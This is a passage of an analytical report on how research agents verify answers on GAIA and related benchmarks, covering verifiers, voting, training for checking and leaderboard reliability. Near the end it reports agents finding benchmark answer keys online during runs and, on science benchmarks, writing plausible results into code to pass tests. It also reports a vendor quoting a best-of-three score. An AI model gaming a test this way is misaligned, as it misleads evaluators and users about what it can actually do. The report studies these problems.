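An agent might also improve because it gets more attempts. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates this effect from that of checking. Its agent, also a version of Qwen3-8B, could clear its history and start again when it got stuck. On text-only GAIA questions, this raised accuracy only from 61.2% to 61.5%. When the agent also checked each candidate answer and compared all the candidates at the end, accuracy reached 69.9%. Each version could make up to 600 tool calls, but the one with checks may have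 used more of them.

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) moves the checks into the run itself. The searching agent periodically pauses and passes its current candidates to separate agents that look for evidence against them. Each returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", with the conditions the candidate fails and suggestions for further searches. In one run, the searching agent had settled on Alibaba as the company in the question. The checking agent found that Alibaba's stock exchange listing year and two facts about its finance chief didn't fit the question, and the searching agent then found the right company, VNET.

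Adding these checks didn't help every model on GAIA. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and rose from 65.0% to 68.0% for one with 9 billion. The percentages are consistent with a test of 103 questions, so each change would be only three answers. After training on the whole process, the smaller model reached 72.8%. Some of that gain may come from better searching, because the training covered searching as well as checking.

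### Human and model feedback during a run

Sashank describes a July 2025 test in which Atla let people or models inspect Open Deep Research's steps on GAIA tasks and correct the agent before it had failed. Human feedback raised the success rate from 58.6% to 78.6%, but feedback from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini had a negligible effect.

The 58.6% baseline seems inconsistent with the description of the tasks. Sashank states that the agent had failed them in all ten earlier runs, although Atla had confirmed that they were solvable. An agent with that record should score close to 0% without help. The percentages may cover a wider set of tasks, but Sashank doesn't explain the discrepancy. The post also omits the number of tasks and whether the human evaluators knew the answers, so the size of the human advantage is uncertain.

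Atla found no gain from using models as evaluators, which seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' results, since both tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Atla's evaluators may have judged the steps without looking anything up, although this isn't clear from the post. If so, they resembled the version of DeepVerifier without lookups, which caught only 6 of 42 wrong answers.

### Newer verifiers

No one appears to have published a test of DeepVerifier with 2026 models, but several newer studies examine verifiers on other kinds of work. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a verifier that compares financial answers with company filings, repeats the calculations, and can decline to judge an answer. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tests a verifier that reviews an agent's finished work on retail and airline tasks.

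*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest of these tests. In 24 investment-banking tasks, agents produced files such as spreadsheets and presentations. Each task had a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria, and the verifier had to decide whether the work met each one. Two bankers independently judged all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Dücker and colleagues also built a verifier agent called Gandalf, which opens the files and chooses what to inspect for each criterion.

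The table shows precision and recall of rejection, calculated from the published figures. For Gandalf, "wrong" means that the work didn't meet a criterion.

| Verifier | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinVerify | 135 of 190 | 65 of 167 | 68% | 71% |
| A single model judging the same financial answers | 70 of 190 | 12 of 167 | 85% | 37% |
| Final check on retail tasks | 83 of 137 | 16 of 92 | 84% | 61% |
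| Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash | 716 of 831 | 111 of 1,633 | 87% | 86% |
| Gandalf with GPT-6.1-Sol | 809 of 831 | 266 of 1,633 | 75% | 97% |

The financial answers show the same trade-off as GAIA-Web, where lookups caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The choice of model matters too. Gandalf missed 115 failures with Gemini 3 Flash and only 22 with GPT-6.1-Sol, but the number of met criteria it wrongly rejected rose from 111 to 266. Dücker and colleagues usually compare verifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score. Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol, too close to establish a difference, even though the mix of errors was very different.

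Verifiers did best when they could compare a fact with a record. FinVerify rejected 94 of 96 wrong numbers in a test based on company filings, but only 11 of 22 wrong answers in a test with many questions about definitions and interpretations. Gandalf misjudged 4.8% of the criteria that required it to match a single figure with its source and 15.4% of those that required it to trace a value between parts of the work. A GAIA answer often requires both skills. Gandalf's task was made easier by rubric criteria that often state the expected value, which a verifier on GAIA doesn't have.

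A verifier can wrongly reject an answer when a lookup fails. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined models that verify reference lists by searching databases for the papers. They caught 97% to 99% of faulty references but also flagged 43% to 48% of sound ones. A cautious rule-based program caught 82% of the faulty references and flagged 5% of the sound ones. The models tended to flag a reference if any one database returned no match, and some treated a temporary database outage as evidence that the paper didn't exist. On the acne question, a verifier that couldn't load the registry should record that it found no evidence, not that the answer is wrong.

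### When most answers are already right

A checking agent's precision depends on the share of answers that are wrong. In Wan and colleagues' test, nearly half were wrong, but the top agent on GAIA's leaderboard gets about 7% wrong.

Suppose DeepVerifier checked 100 answers from such an agent and still rejected 71% of wrong answers and 21% of right ones. It would reject five of the seven wrong answers and about 19 of the 93 right ones, so its precision would fall from 75% to about 20%. Retrying the rejected questions could correct at most five answers and might replace about 19 right answers with wrong ones. Even with the lower error rates that Gandalf achieved with Gemini 3 Flash, about half of the rejected answers would be right.

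A strong agent's mistakes may also be harder to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the errors that the agent it checks tends to make. It recommends testing verifiers on the agent's real errors rather than artificial ones.

The same argument limits the value of repeated checks. DeepVerifier accepted 12 of the 42 wrong answers, or 29%. If every wrong answer had the same 29% chance of passing each check, a second check would reduce the 12 to three or four, and a third to about one. But if the verifier always accepts those same 12, repeating the check will catch none of them.

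A verifier that only rejects answers can still be useful, because it keeps wrong ones from users. On the retail tasks in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, the share of runs that ended with an accepted but wrong result fell from 58% to 21% with the verifier, while the share that succeeded barely changed, from 38% to 40%. On GAIA, though, rejecting an answer does not by itself raise the score.

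### What checking costs

A check can cost less than the original work or several times as much. In the banking test, Dücker and colleagues compared the cost of one round of checks with the cost of producing the work, using Gemini 3 Flash for every verifier.

| Verifier | What it examines | Criteria misjudged | Cost relative to the original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The files, choosing its own checks | 9.2% | 0.7 times |
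| Archipelago | Text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 3.3 times |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 3.7 times |
| AutoRubric | The trace, without the files | 11.1% | 5.6 times |

AutoRubric was expensive because it sent the whole trace to the model again for every criterion. Gandalf checked about half of a task's criteria in one session, so it could reuse what it had already read. Smaller batches improved Gandalf's accuracy slightly, up to a point, but checking four criteria at a time cost seven times as much as checking 64. RewardKit, which also works inside the agent's files, matched Gandalf's accuracy almost exactly at a lower cost, so the savings probably come from working inside the files rather than from anything specific to Gandalf.

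DeepVerifier limits the extra work by asking at most three questions and stopping once it accepts an answer. Wan and colleagues note that a developer could stop after three or four rounds with little loss. Each round still adds searches and waiting time, including for right answers that the verifier wrongly sends back.

### When the verifier trusts the same bad evidence

A verifier may repeat an agent's mistake because it reads the same misleading page. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested a similar problem with the text a search tool returns. In one case, a historical archive contained 4,772 documents dated 1920. The tool stopped at 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)", so an agent could reasonably conclude that there were only 20.

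Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on misleading output of this kind and asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the tool's output supported each one. The models accepted the false answer all 90 times. When the output included the missing information, such as the total of 4,772, they rejected the false answer all 90 times.

The misleading output did support the answers, so the models were judging them as instructed. Jeffries therefore ran a control in which two models each judged 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. The table shows how many times the models accepted a false answer, out of 92 verdicts.

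| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

Asking the verifiers whether an answer was correct made no difference until they had new evidence. Even with that evidence, many still accepted the false answers when asked only whether they were supported. A verifier therefore needs to be asked whether the claim is true and to have a source that doesn't share the original problem.

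Independent searches don't guarantee such a source. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a verifier that searches for evidence on each statement separately and doesn't count the first agent's explanation as evidence. This prevents it from accepting a claim just because the agent argued for it well, but its search may still return the same false page the agent used. Dou and colleagues' searching and checking agents share search tools, so they could also find the same false page. The reviewing agent in the MisKnow-Agent tests may have failed for this reason.

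Whether DeepVerifier avoids this problem depends on the source it names in each follow-up question. For the question about Brindle and Orison, a follow-up about the ProcurementPulse review would only confirm the false answer, but one about the arrival records could refute it.

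## Repeating runs, voting and building checks into the agent

A developer can also try to catch wrong answers without a separate verifier. The agent can attempt a question several times and submit the most common answer, review its work after each step, or learn during training to check more often. All three methods usually rely on the same model and search engine as the original attempt, so they can repeat its mistakes.

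### What a vote can add

Suppose each run has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. A majority of three runs is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If an agent answers a question in three independent runs, each with probability *p* of being correct, a majority vote is correct when at least two runs are. If *p* is 0.6, voting raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8% (0.216 for three correct runs plus 0.432 for exactly two). If *p* is 0.4, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2%. If the runs all share the same errors, an agent with 60% accuracy stays at 60% however many runs the developer pays for.

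The formula assumes that the right answer needs more than half the votes. On GAIA it often needs fewer, because the wrong votes can be split among many possible answers. Three runs at the astronaut question might return "White; 5876", "White; 5760" and "Anders; 8820", a three-way tie. If no two runs ever give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins whenever at least two runs find it. When only one run finds it, it wins a third of the time if the software breaks ties at random. With *p* at 0.6, the right answer's overall chance of winning is 0.648 + 0.288/3, or 74.4%.

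| Chance that one run is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Commonest of three, wrong answers all different | Commonest of five, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 92.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 49.6% | 71.5% |

Picking the commonest answer can therefore help even an agent that is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are scattered.

### Why runs make the same mistakes

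Agreement between runs of one agent is not cross-verification, because all of them may have read the same page. The runs usually use the same search engine, and similar queries tend to return the same top page. They also use the same model, so they are prone to the same errors in recalling facts and reading sources. If NASA's biography of White came first in all three runs on the astronaut question, each run would convert "4-day mission" to 5,760 minutes, and the vote would be unanimous.

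Voting would also have done little against the planted documents in *DRNOISE*, because GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer to most of the questions it could otherwise solve.

Using several models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that classical results on combining predictions assume independent errors, but language-model agents often share training data and fail in similar ways.

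*JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report from a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, found that its agent's score on GAIA's public questions varied with the search engine. The agent scored 75.2% with Google, 70.9% with DuckDuckGo and 58.8% with Bing. The team suggests that the Google service it used did better because it allowed finer filters, such as date and location. Repeated runs with Bing would all have drawn on the same poor results. Merging the results of all three engines gave 68.5%, less than Google alone, so adding sources can also bring in worse ones.

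### How often runs agree

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, measured agreement directly. They ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 public questions. If *p̂* is the share of the five runs that got a question right, the question's outcome consistency is

(2*p̂* − 1)².

A question's score is 1 if all five runs are right or all five are wrong, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent's score is the average over all questions.

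The consistency scores on Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page range from 0.58 to 0.84. Three agents that answered 69% to 79% of questions correctly scored 0.84, but so did the least accurate agent, which answered 12.9% correctly. An agent that fails the same questions on every run is perfectly consistent on those questions.

Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* page gives GPT-5.5's accuracy as 62.8%, and the model's outcome consistency was 0.60. If it had a 62.8% chance of solving each question and its runs were independent, the expected consistency would be only about 0.25. The measured score is higher because GPT-5.5 nearly always solved some questions and nearly always failed others, and voting can do little for either group. Outcome consistency doesn't measure whether failed runs gave the same wrong answer.

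The researchers turned off random word choice in models that allowed it, so runs in normal use may agree less often. They also blocked several ways for agents to get GAIA's answers, because runs could agree simply by finding the same leaked answer. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier formula gave zero to any question on which the five runs didn't all agree, so older consistency scores are lower and can't be compared with current ones.

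According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a question, which adds variation between runs.

A developer could submit the answer with the highest confidence rating instead of voting, but the ratings are weak evidence. The Princeton agents rated their own answers after each run, and the researchers counted how often a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. The share ranged from 57% to 80% across agents, and the most accurate agent had the lowest share. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers compared answers across all questions, so these results don't directly test a choice between two answers to the same question.

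### What voting and comparing achieved on GAIA

The most useful comparison of voting methods dates from mid-2025, when agents were much weaker. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), King Zhu, Hanhao Li and colleagues at OPPO ran a GPT-4.1 agent four times on each public GAIA question and compared three ways of choosing an answer.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One run | 55.8% |
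| Commonest of four answers | 56.8% |
| A model scores each answer separately; the highest score wins | 59.4% |
| A model compares all four side by side | 63.0% |
| At least one of the four runs is right | 69.1% |

The last row is the upper limit on what choosing among the four answers could achieve. It isn't a method, because finding the right run every time would require the answer key.

Voting gained only one percentage point, while the side-by-side comparison gained about seven. A vote discards a right answer that only one run found, but a model comparing the answers can still pick it.

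The four runs often failed on the same questions. If each run had failed independently 44.2% of the time, at least one would have been right on 96% of questions, rather than 69.1%. Some questions were too hard for this agent even with repeated attempts.

Different models were less likely than repeated runs of one model to solve the same questions. When the OPPO team combined one run each from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, at least one was right on 74.5% of questions. Gemini and the two Claude models scored only 42% to 50% on their own, but solved questions that repeated runs of GPT-4.1 missed. The team published no score for a method of choosing among the four answers, so it isn't clear how much of this advantage an agent could use.

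The JD.com team later combined two kinds of agent. A single agent that chose each action as it went scored 71.5%, and a group of agents for planning, retrieval and reasoning scored 70.3%. A critic model then compared parts of both traces and wrote the final answer, which raised the score to 75.2%. The gain over the single agent is about six questions, so chance could explain much of it. At least one of three runs of the full system was right on 82.4% of questions. The system scored 67.1% on GAIA's withheld questions.

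Adding agents didn't always help. When JD.com's researchers added a browser-operating agent to the planning team, the score fell to 52.7% or 58.8%, depending on how the agents were arranged.

Repeated runs are also expensive. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* that parallel runs repeat tool calls, so four runs cost roughly four times as much as one.

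### Checking after each step

A check during the run could correct a mistake before later steps build on it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for when this helps. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right without a check. The check catches a real error with probability *c* and then fixes it with probability *r*. It wrongly flags a correct step with probability *f* and then spoils it with probability *b*. The chance that the step ends up right is

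*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

On the astronaut question, suppose a check catches 20% of errors, fixes 75% of those and never flags a correct link. The accuracy of each of the eight links then rises from 95% to 95.75%, and that of the whole chain from 66% to 71%. If the same check also flags 10% of correct links and makes 30% of those wrong, the chain's accuracy falls to 55%. (The 20% and 75% come from Dastidar's test on whole spreadsheet tasks, and the 10% and 30% are invented.) Because most links are already correct, even a low rate of harmful corrections can outweigh the useful ones.

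The OPPO team found no clear gain on GAIA from having a model reflect after every step. The overall score went from 55.8% without reflection to 55.2% with it, and the Level 2 score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Reflecting only after steps that another model had scored below 2 out of 10 gave an overall score of 56.4%, which is one more correct answer than without reflection.

This is partly because the reflecting model was instructed to judge a step only from the step's own record, and to flag a problem only if there was clear evidence, such as an explicit error or a missing output. The model couldn't look anything up, so, like DeepVerifier without lookups, it could catch little beyond obvious failures.

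Generating four possible actions at each step and keeping the best scored somewhat higher, at 58.8%. With this method, the agent solved ten of the 26 Level 3 questions, compared with seven in the basic version.

### One company's breakdown of its agent

In a July 2026 paper, Dastidar and co-authors try to separate the effect of checking from that of everything else in Leni, a commercial agent sold as an AI business analyst. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company behind Leni, so the authors are assessing their own product, which they acknowledge in the paper. Nobody has independently replicated the results.

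A planner running on Claude Opus 4.6 gives each step of a GAIA question to another agent. A small specialist model chooses which larger model should handle the step. A second small specialist model turns the raw result into a record with a value, a citation, a confidence flag and any error. In a verification loop, the planner compares this record with the original task and changes the plan if something is wrong.

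| Version | Correct on GAIA's public questions |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with tools | About 60% |
| With a planner directing other agents | About 70% |
| With each step sent to a suitable model | About 74% |
| With the verification loop | 75.2% |

By this account, the software structure and the choice of models added about 14 points, and the loop added about one. The first three figures are internal estimates, and the company didn't record how it selected the runs behind them. One point is only about two questions, so the loop's effect on GAIA is unclear. The planner changed its plan on about 38% of questions, mostly because a source had failed, so the loop seems to have dealt more with missing information than with false information.

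The company's spreadsheet test measured the checking more carefully. Separate software recalculated each formula, and a small model compared the results with the task. The model flagged eight of 397 spreadsheets, all of them wrong, and the agent repaired six. It missed another 32, so it caught only 20% of the wrong spreadsheets. When the model that had produced the spreadsheets also checked them, repairs fell from six to two. This result came from a single preliminary run, but it suggests that a model is a poor judge of its own work even when given the recalculated values.

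The paper also corrects the company's advertised GAIA score of 77.6%, or 128 of 165. Dastidar regraded 803 stored runs with GAIA's official scoring program. The advertised score was based on the best of three attempts at each Level 1 question, and its Level 3 results came from more than one set of runs. Picking the best attempt requires the answer key, which a user doesn't have. With one attempt per question, the score was 124 of 165, or 75.2%. Counting every question solved in any stored run would have given 83.0%.

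Another audit looked for leaked answers, since copies of GAIA's public questions are available online. In 25 of the 803 runs, the trace contained the address of a known copy, nearly always in search results that the agent didn't open. Seven of those runs counted towards the 75.2%, and all seven were correct. If the agent copied all seven answers, the score falls to 117 of 165, or 70.9%. The audit searched only for known addresses, so it could have missed other copies.

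Four complete runs at Level 1 scored 44, 43, 43 and 43 out of 53. But even between the two most similar runs, five questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, so a stable total doesn't mean the same answers are right each time.

### Training an agent to check

Agents may stop early partly because their training rewards only the final answer. In a common method, the model attempts each question several times and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for that question's attempts and dividing by their standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

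Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the acne question. In four it submits 90 from the first page it opens, in two it submits 90 after checking the registry, and in two it submits a wrong number. The average reward is 0.75, so the six right attempts each score about +0.58, whether or not the model checked the registry, and the two wrong ones each score about −1.73. If all eight had been right, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing about checking from this question.

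With this kind of reward, a check raises the agent's score only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and can lower it if the extra searches use up the permitted steps. Training on questions where the first answer is usually right therefore does little to teach a model to check, but training on harder questions can encourage checking. In Shao and colleagues' study, small search agents answered without adequate evidence less often if they had been trained with reinforcement learning.

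Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba also blame the example traces. Developers often train an agent on traces in which a stronger model goes straight to the right answer. These traces rarely show a model rejecting a plausible candidate, so the agent learns to accept early results. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* reports that search agents often stopped with plenty of tool calls left. Its researchers then told the agent to continue after its first answer and look for alternatives.

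The Alibaba team trained its own agent, Marco DeepResearch, on data with checks at two stages. To write a question, the software starts from the answer and proposes two or three vague conditions that describe it. A second model then searches for anything else that meets them. If it finds something, a third model adds a condition, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. This is meant to leave only one right answer, because training on an ambiguous question can penalize a correct result. The team generated more than 12,000 questions with this method and a second one that starts from web pages. In a manual review of 100 questions, fewer than 10% had a clear mismatch between question and answer.

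To create example traces, a main agent divides each question into parts and a second agent searches for the answers. A third agent uses the web to check every partial result and the final answer, and any step that fails is retried. The team converts the exchange into the trace of a single agent, so the model is trained on examples of results being rejected and corrected. Wan and colleagues also trained a model on examples of checking, but theirs came from DeepVerifier's judgments of finished answers.

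Marco DeepResearch then goes through reinforcement learning, which still rewards only the final answer. Its distinguishing features are its training data and the checks during a run. The table shows how each change affected its percentage score on text-only GAIA questions.

| Change | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that training questions have one answer | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Adding example traces with checks | 57.6 | 62.8 |
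| Reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Checking candidate answers during a run | 61.5 | 69.9 |

These gains can't be added together, because the tests started from different versions of the model. The traces with checks raised the score by 5.2 points, or about five questions if the test had the usual 103, but by only 0.2 to 2.0 points on three other benchmarks. The team added these traces to the existing ones instead of replacing any, so the extra data may account for some of the improvement.

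Checking during a run helped Marco DeepResearch most, and brought it close to the 70.4% scored by the best agent of similar size. However, the agent verifies its own work, so one misleading page could cause errors in both its search and its check.

### Comparing the remedies

The GAIA results below come from different agents and sets of questions, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

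| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can't catch | Extra cost | GAIA score without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Occasional slips that differ between runs | A mistake that most runs share | Three more runs for a vote among four | 55.8% and 56.8% in the OPPO test |
| Comparing several answers | The same slips, and a right answer that only one run found | A question that every run got wrong | The extra runs and a comparison | 55.8% and 63.0% in the OPPO test; 71.5% and 75.2% for *JoyAgent-JDGenie* |
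| Reflecting after each step, without lookups | Failed commands and missing results | A plausible false claim | At least one model call per step | 55.8% and 55.2% in the OPPO test |
| A planner that checks each result | Failed sources and results that don't fit the task | A false value that fits the task | More model calls; total not published | About 74% and 75.2%, according to Dastidar |
| Training on traces with checks | A habit of accepting the first plausible answer | False pages that also pass the agent's checks | Producing the traces and training the model | 57.6% and 62.8% for Zhu and colleagues |
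| Checking candidate answers during a run | Candidates that conflict with evidence the agent can find | Errors that the search and the check share | More tool calls, up to a limit of 600 per question | 61.5% and 69.9% for Zhu and colleagues |

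## What a GAIA score says about sourcing

A GAIA score is only indirect evidence of how well an agent handled its sources, because an agent can match the answer key without checking anything and can fail to match it even after checking every step.

### Unchecked answers that score as right

An unverified answer can match the key in at least four ways.

| How the agent got the answer | Example | What the trace would show |
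|---|---|---|
| A lucky guess | It can't open the acne trial's record and submits 90 as a plausible size | Failed fetches, then an answer |
| A remembered fact | It knows the exact length of Gemini 4 from training | The figure in its notes before any page that contains it |
| One unchecked page | It reads "90 patients" in Veeva's copy of the registry | One relevant page, then the answer |
| The answer key | It searches for the text of the astronaut question and finds the GAIA paper, which prints "White; 5876" | A page with both the question and the answer |

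Some correct answers are better supported than others. If a model remembers how long the Gemini 4 mission lasted and then confirms it on NASA's mission page, the answer has good support. One page is also enough when the question specifies a source and the agent opened it. Lucky guesses are probably rare on GAIA, because most answers are names or numbers with many plausible alternatives.

### Careful answers that score as wrong

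Websites can change after an annotator has written the answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points. Many GAIA questions include dates, which reduce this risk but don't remove it.

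An agent can give a defensible answer to an ambiguous question and still be marked wrong, because the answer key accepts only one. It can also lose a point over formatting, for example by writing "5,876" with a comma, as the astronaut question instructs.

Finally, the answer key may be wrong. The audit behind GAIA-Verified found defects in about 16% of the public tasks. A careful agent won't lose the point on every defective task, since it may happen to choose the expected answer to an ambiguous question.

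Zhu and colleagues suggest a correction for faulty keys. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the agent's measured score is *p*₀, they estimate its true success rate as

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*₀.

This formula counts an answer as right if it matches a correct answer key or differs from a wrong one. If 5% of keys are wrong, a measured score of 40% is corrected to 41%, and a score of 93% to about 89%. The formula assumes that agents match wrong keys as often as correct ones and that any answer that differs from a wrong key is right. Neither is likely to hold on GAIA, so the result is only a rough guide. It still points to something odd about very high scores, because an agent that matches a wrong key has either repeated the annotator's mistake or found the answer key.

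### Why guessing pays

GAIA gives zero points for either a wrong answer or a blank, so an agent that submits an answer with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points.

If an error cost one point, the expected score would be

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is above zero only if *p* is above 50%. With a penalty of *k* points, answering pays only above *k*/(*k* + 1). A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%.

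A penalty for wrong answers also makes checking more valuable. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of an answer, and one more search would show whether it is right without supplying an alternative. On GAIA, which has no such penalty, the agent can expect 0.6 points with or without the search. If a wrong answer lost one point, the agent could expect 0.2 points without the search. With the search, it could expect 0.6 points, because it would submit the answer only if it was right and otherwise leave a blank.

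The table compares two invented agents on 100 questions.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Blank | GAIA points | Points if each error costs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Leaves doubtful answers blank | 57 | 13 | 30 | 57 | 44 |

GAIA ranks the guesser higher, although a user who can't check the answers would probably prefer the other agent.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report the effect of this incentive on AssistantBench, a similar test of web research. Some agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient.

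A penalty would work only if agents could judge their own answers. In Princeton's tests, the agents' confidence ratings often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Current scores

The score of 93.36% that Hugging Face lists for June 2026 comes from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22. The system scored 97.85% at Level 1, 91.82% at Level 2 and 87.76% at Level 3. Of the 300 questions whose answers are withheld, it got about 20 wrong. Hugging Face notes that the GAIA paper averages several runs where possible, while the leaderboard shows only the best run. It has closed the leaderboard for the public questions, which it considers "no longer informative".

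Reporting an agent's best run instead of its average raises its score slightly. If the score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs would be about 1.7 points above the average.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs different models through the same software on GAIA's 165 public questions. The highest score on its *GAIA Benchmark* page is 64.85%, from Claude Opus 4. Each result comes from a single run. Princeton has paused adding models, so none is newer than August 2025.

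Older models can't explain the whole gap between the two leaderboards. The system that scored 93.36% combines four models, the largest of which are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In Princeton's runs, GPT-5 scored 62.80% and Opus 4.1 scored no more than 28.48%. The rest of the gap could come from better agent software, different questions, choosing the best run, tuning to the benchmark, or leaked answers. Without the system's traces, an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

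Agent software alone can make a large difference. Princeton ran several models in both its own general-purpose agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research.

| Model | Princeton's agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.24% | 35.76% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.18% | 47.88% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 54.55% | 55.76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36% | 28.48% |

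Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28 points higher on GAIA when it ran in a different agent. In Princeton's agent, it answered one fewer question correctly than Claude Opus 4 and cost $122 to run, compared with $666. A GAIA score therefore measures the model and agent together, and a developer who uses the same model in other software may get a very different result.

### What HAL's traces revealed

HAL covers nine benchmarks and 21,730 runs. Kapoor and colleagues examined 1,634 traces from AssistantBench and two science benchmarks using Docent, a program that uses language models to look for specified behaviours. They didn't analyse any GAIA traces this way, so their findings show what can happen on GAIA but not how often it does.

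In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent found the benchmark's answer on Hugging Face or in an arXiv paper. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes a run in which the dataset appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's search results, and the agent opened the benchmark's page and found the answer there. On the science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

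Agents that tried to verify a result, for instance by comparing search results or testing their code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, because an agent may have more opportunity to check on an easier task. Still, it suggests that final-answer scores partly reflect whether agents verify their results.

The traces also show some failures that had little to do with evidence. On AssistantBench and one of the science benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks. Across all three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

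In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, an outside audit of HAL, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined whether answers could reach an agent through its training, its searches or the test software. For GAIA, they judged that an agent could look up the answers in its searches, with nothing known to stop it. They could not establish whether this had happened in the runs they audited, which used Open Deep Research.

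HAL's records list 29 visits to copies of GAIA by Princeton's general-purpose agent, which has Princeton's highest GAIA scores. Yang and colleagues did not count these visits against Open Deep Research, since one agent's behaviour isn't evidence about another's. The visits show that the risk is real for the general-purpose agent, though opening a copy doesn't prove that it used the answer.

### Leaked answers found during a run

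Search-time contamination means finding a benchmark's own questions or answers on the web during a run. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, published measurements from six medical benchmarks. Most of their tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba with fully visible traces. They looked for three events:

- The search results include an address associated with benchmarks or exam questions, such as a Hugging Face dataset.
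- The agent opens a page that contains the question's wording but not the answer.
- The agent opens a page that contains both.

On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page with the answer for 24% of the questions. On the other five benchmarks, the share ranged from about 1% to 8%.

Leaked answers had a strong effect on accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leak and 79% of the time one step later. Steps without an answer counted as wrong, which lowers the earlier figure. A suspicious address alone had no consistent effect. When one appeared, accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two.

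Wang and colleagues report that the largest score inflation was 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address appeared. But the questions without a suspicious address may have been harder. The agent found a leaked answer to only three of the 149 questions, and counting those three as wrong would lower its score by 2 points. On MedMCQA, leaving out every question with a leaked answer lowers the score from about 87% to 85%.

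An agent can also find many leaked answers without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

Nobody appears to have measured how much access to copies of GAIA inflates agents' scores. The nearest estimate is a worst-case drop of about four points in Dastidar's audit of Leni. Measuring the inflation properly would require running the same agent on the same questions with and without that access.

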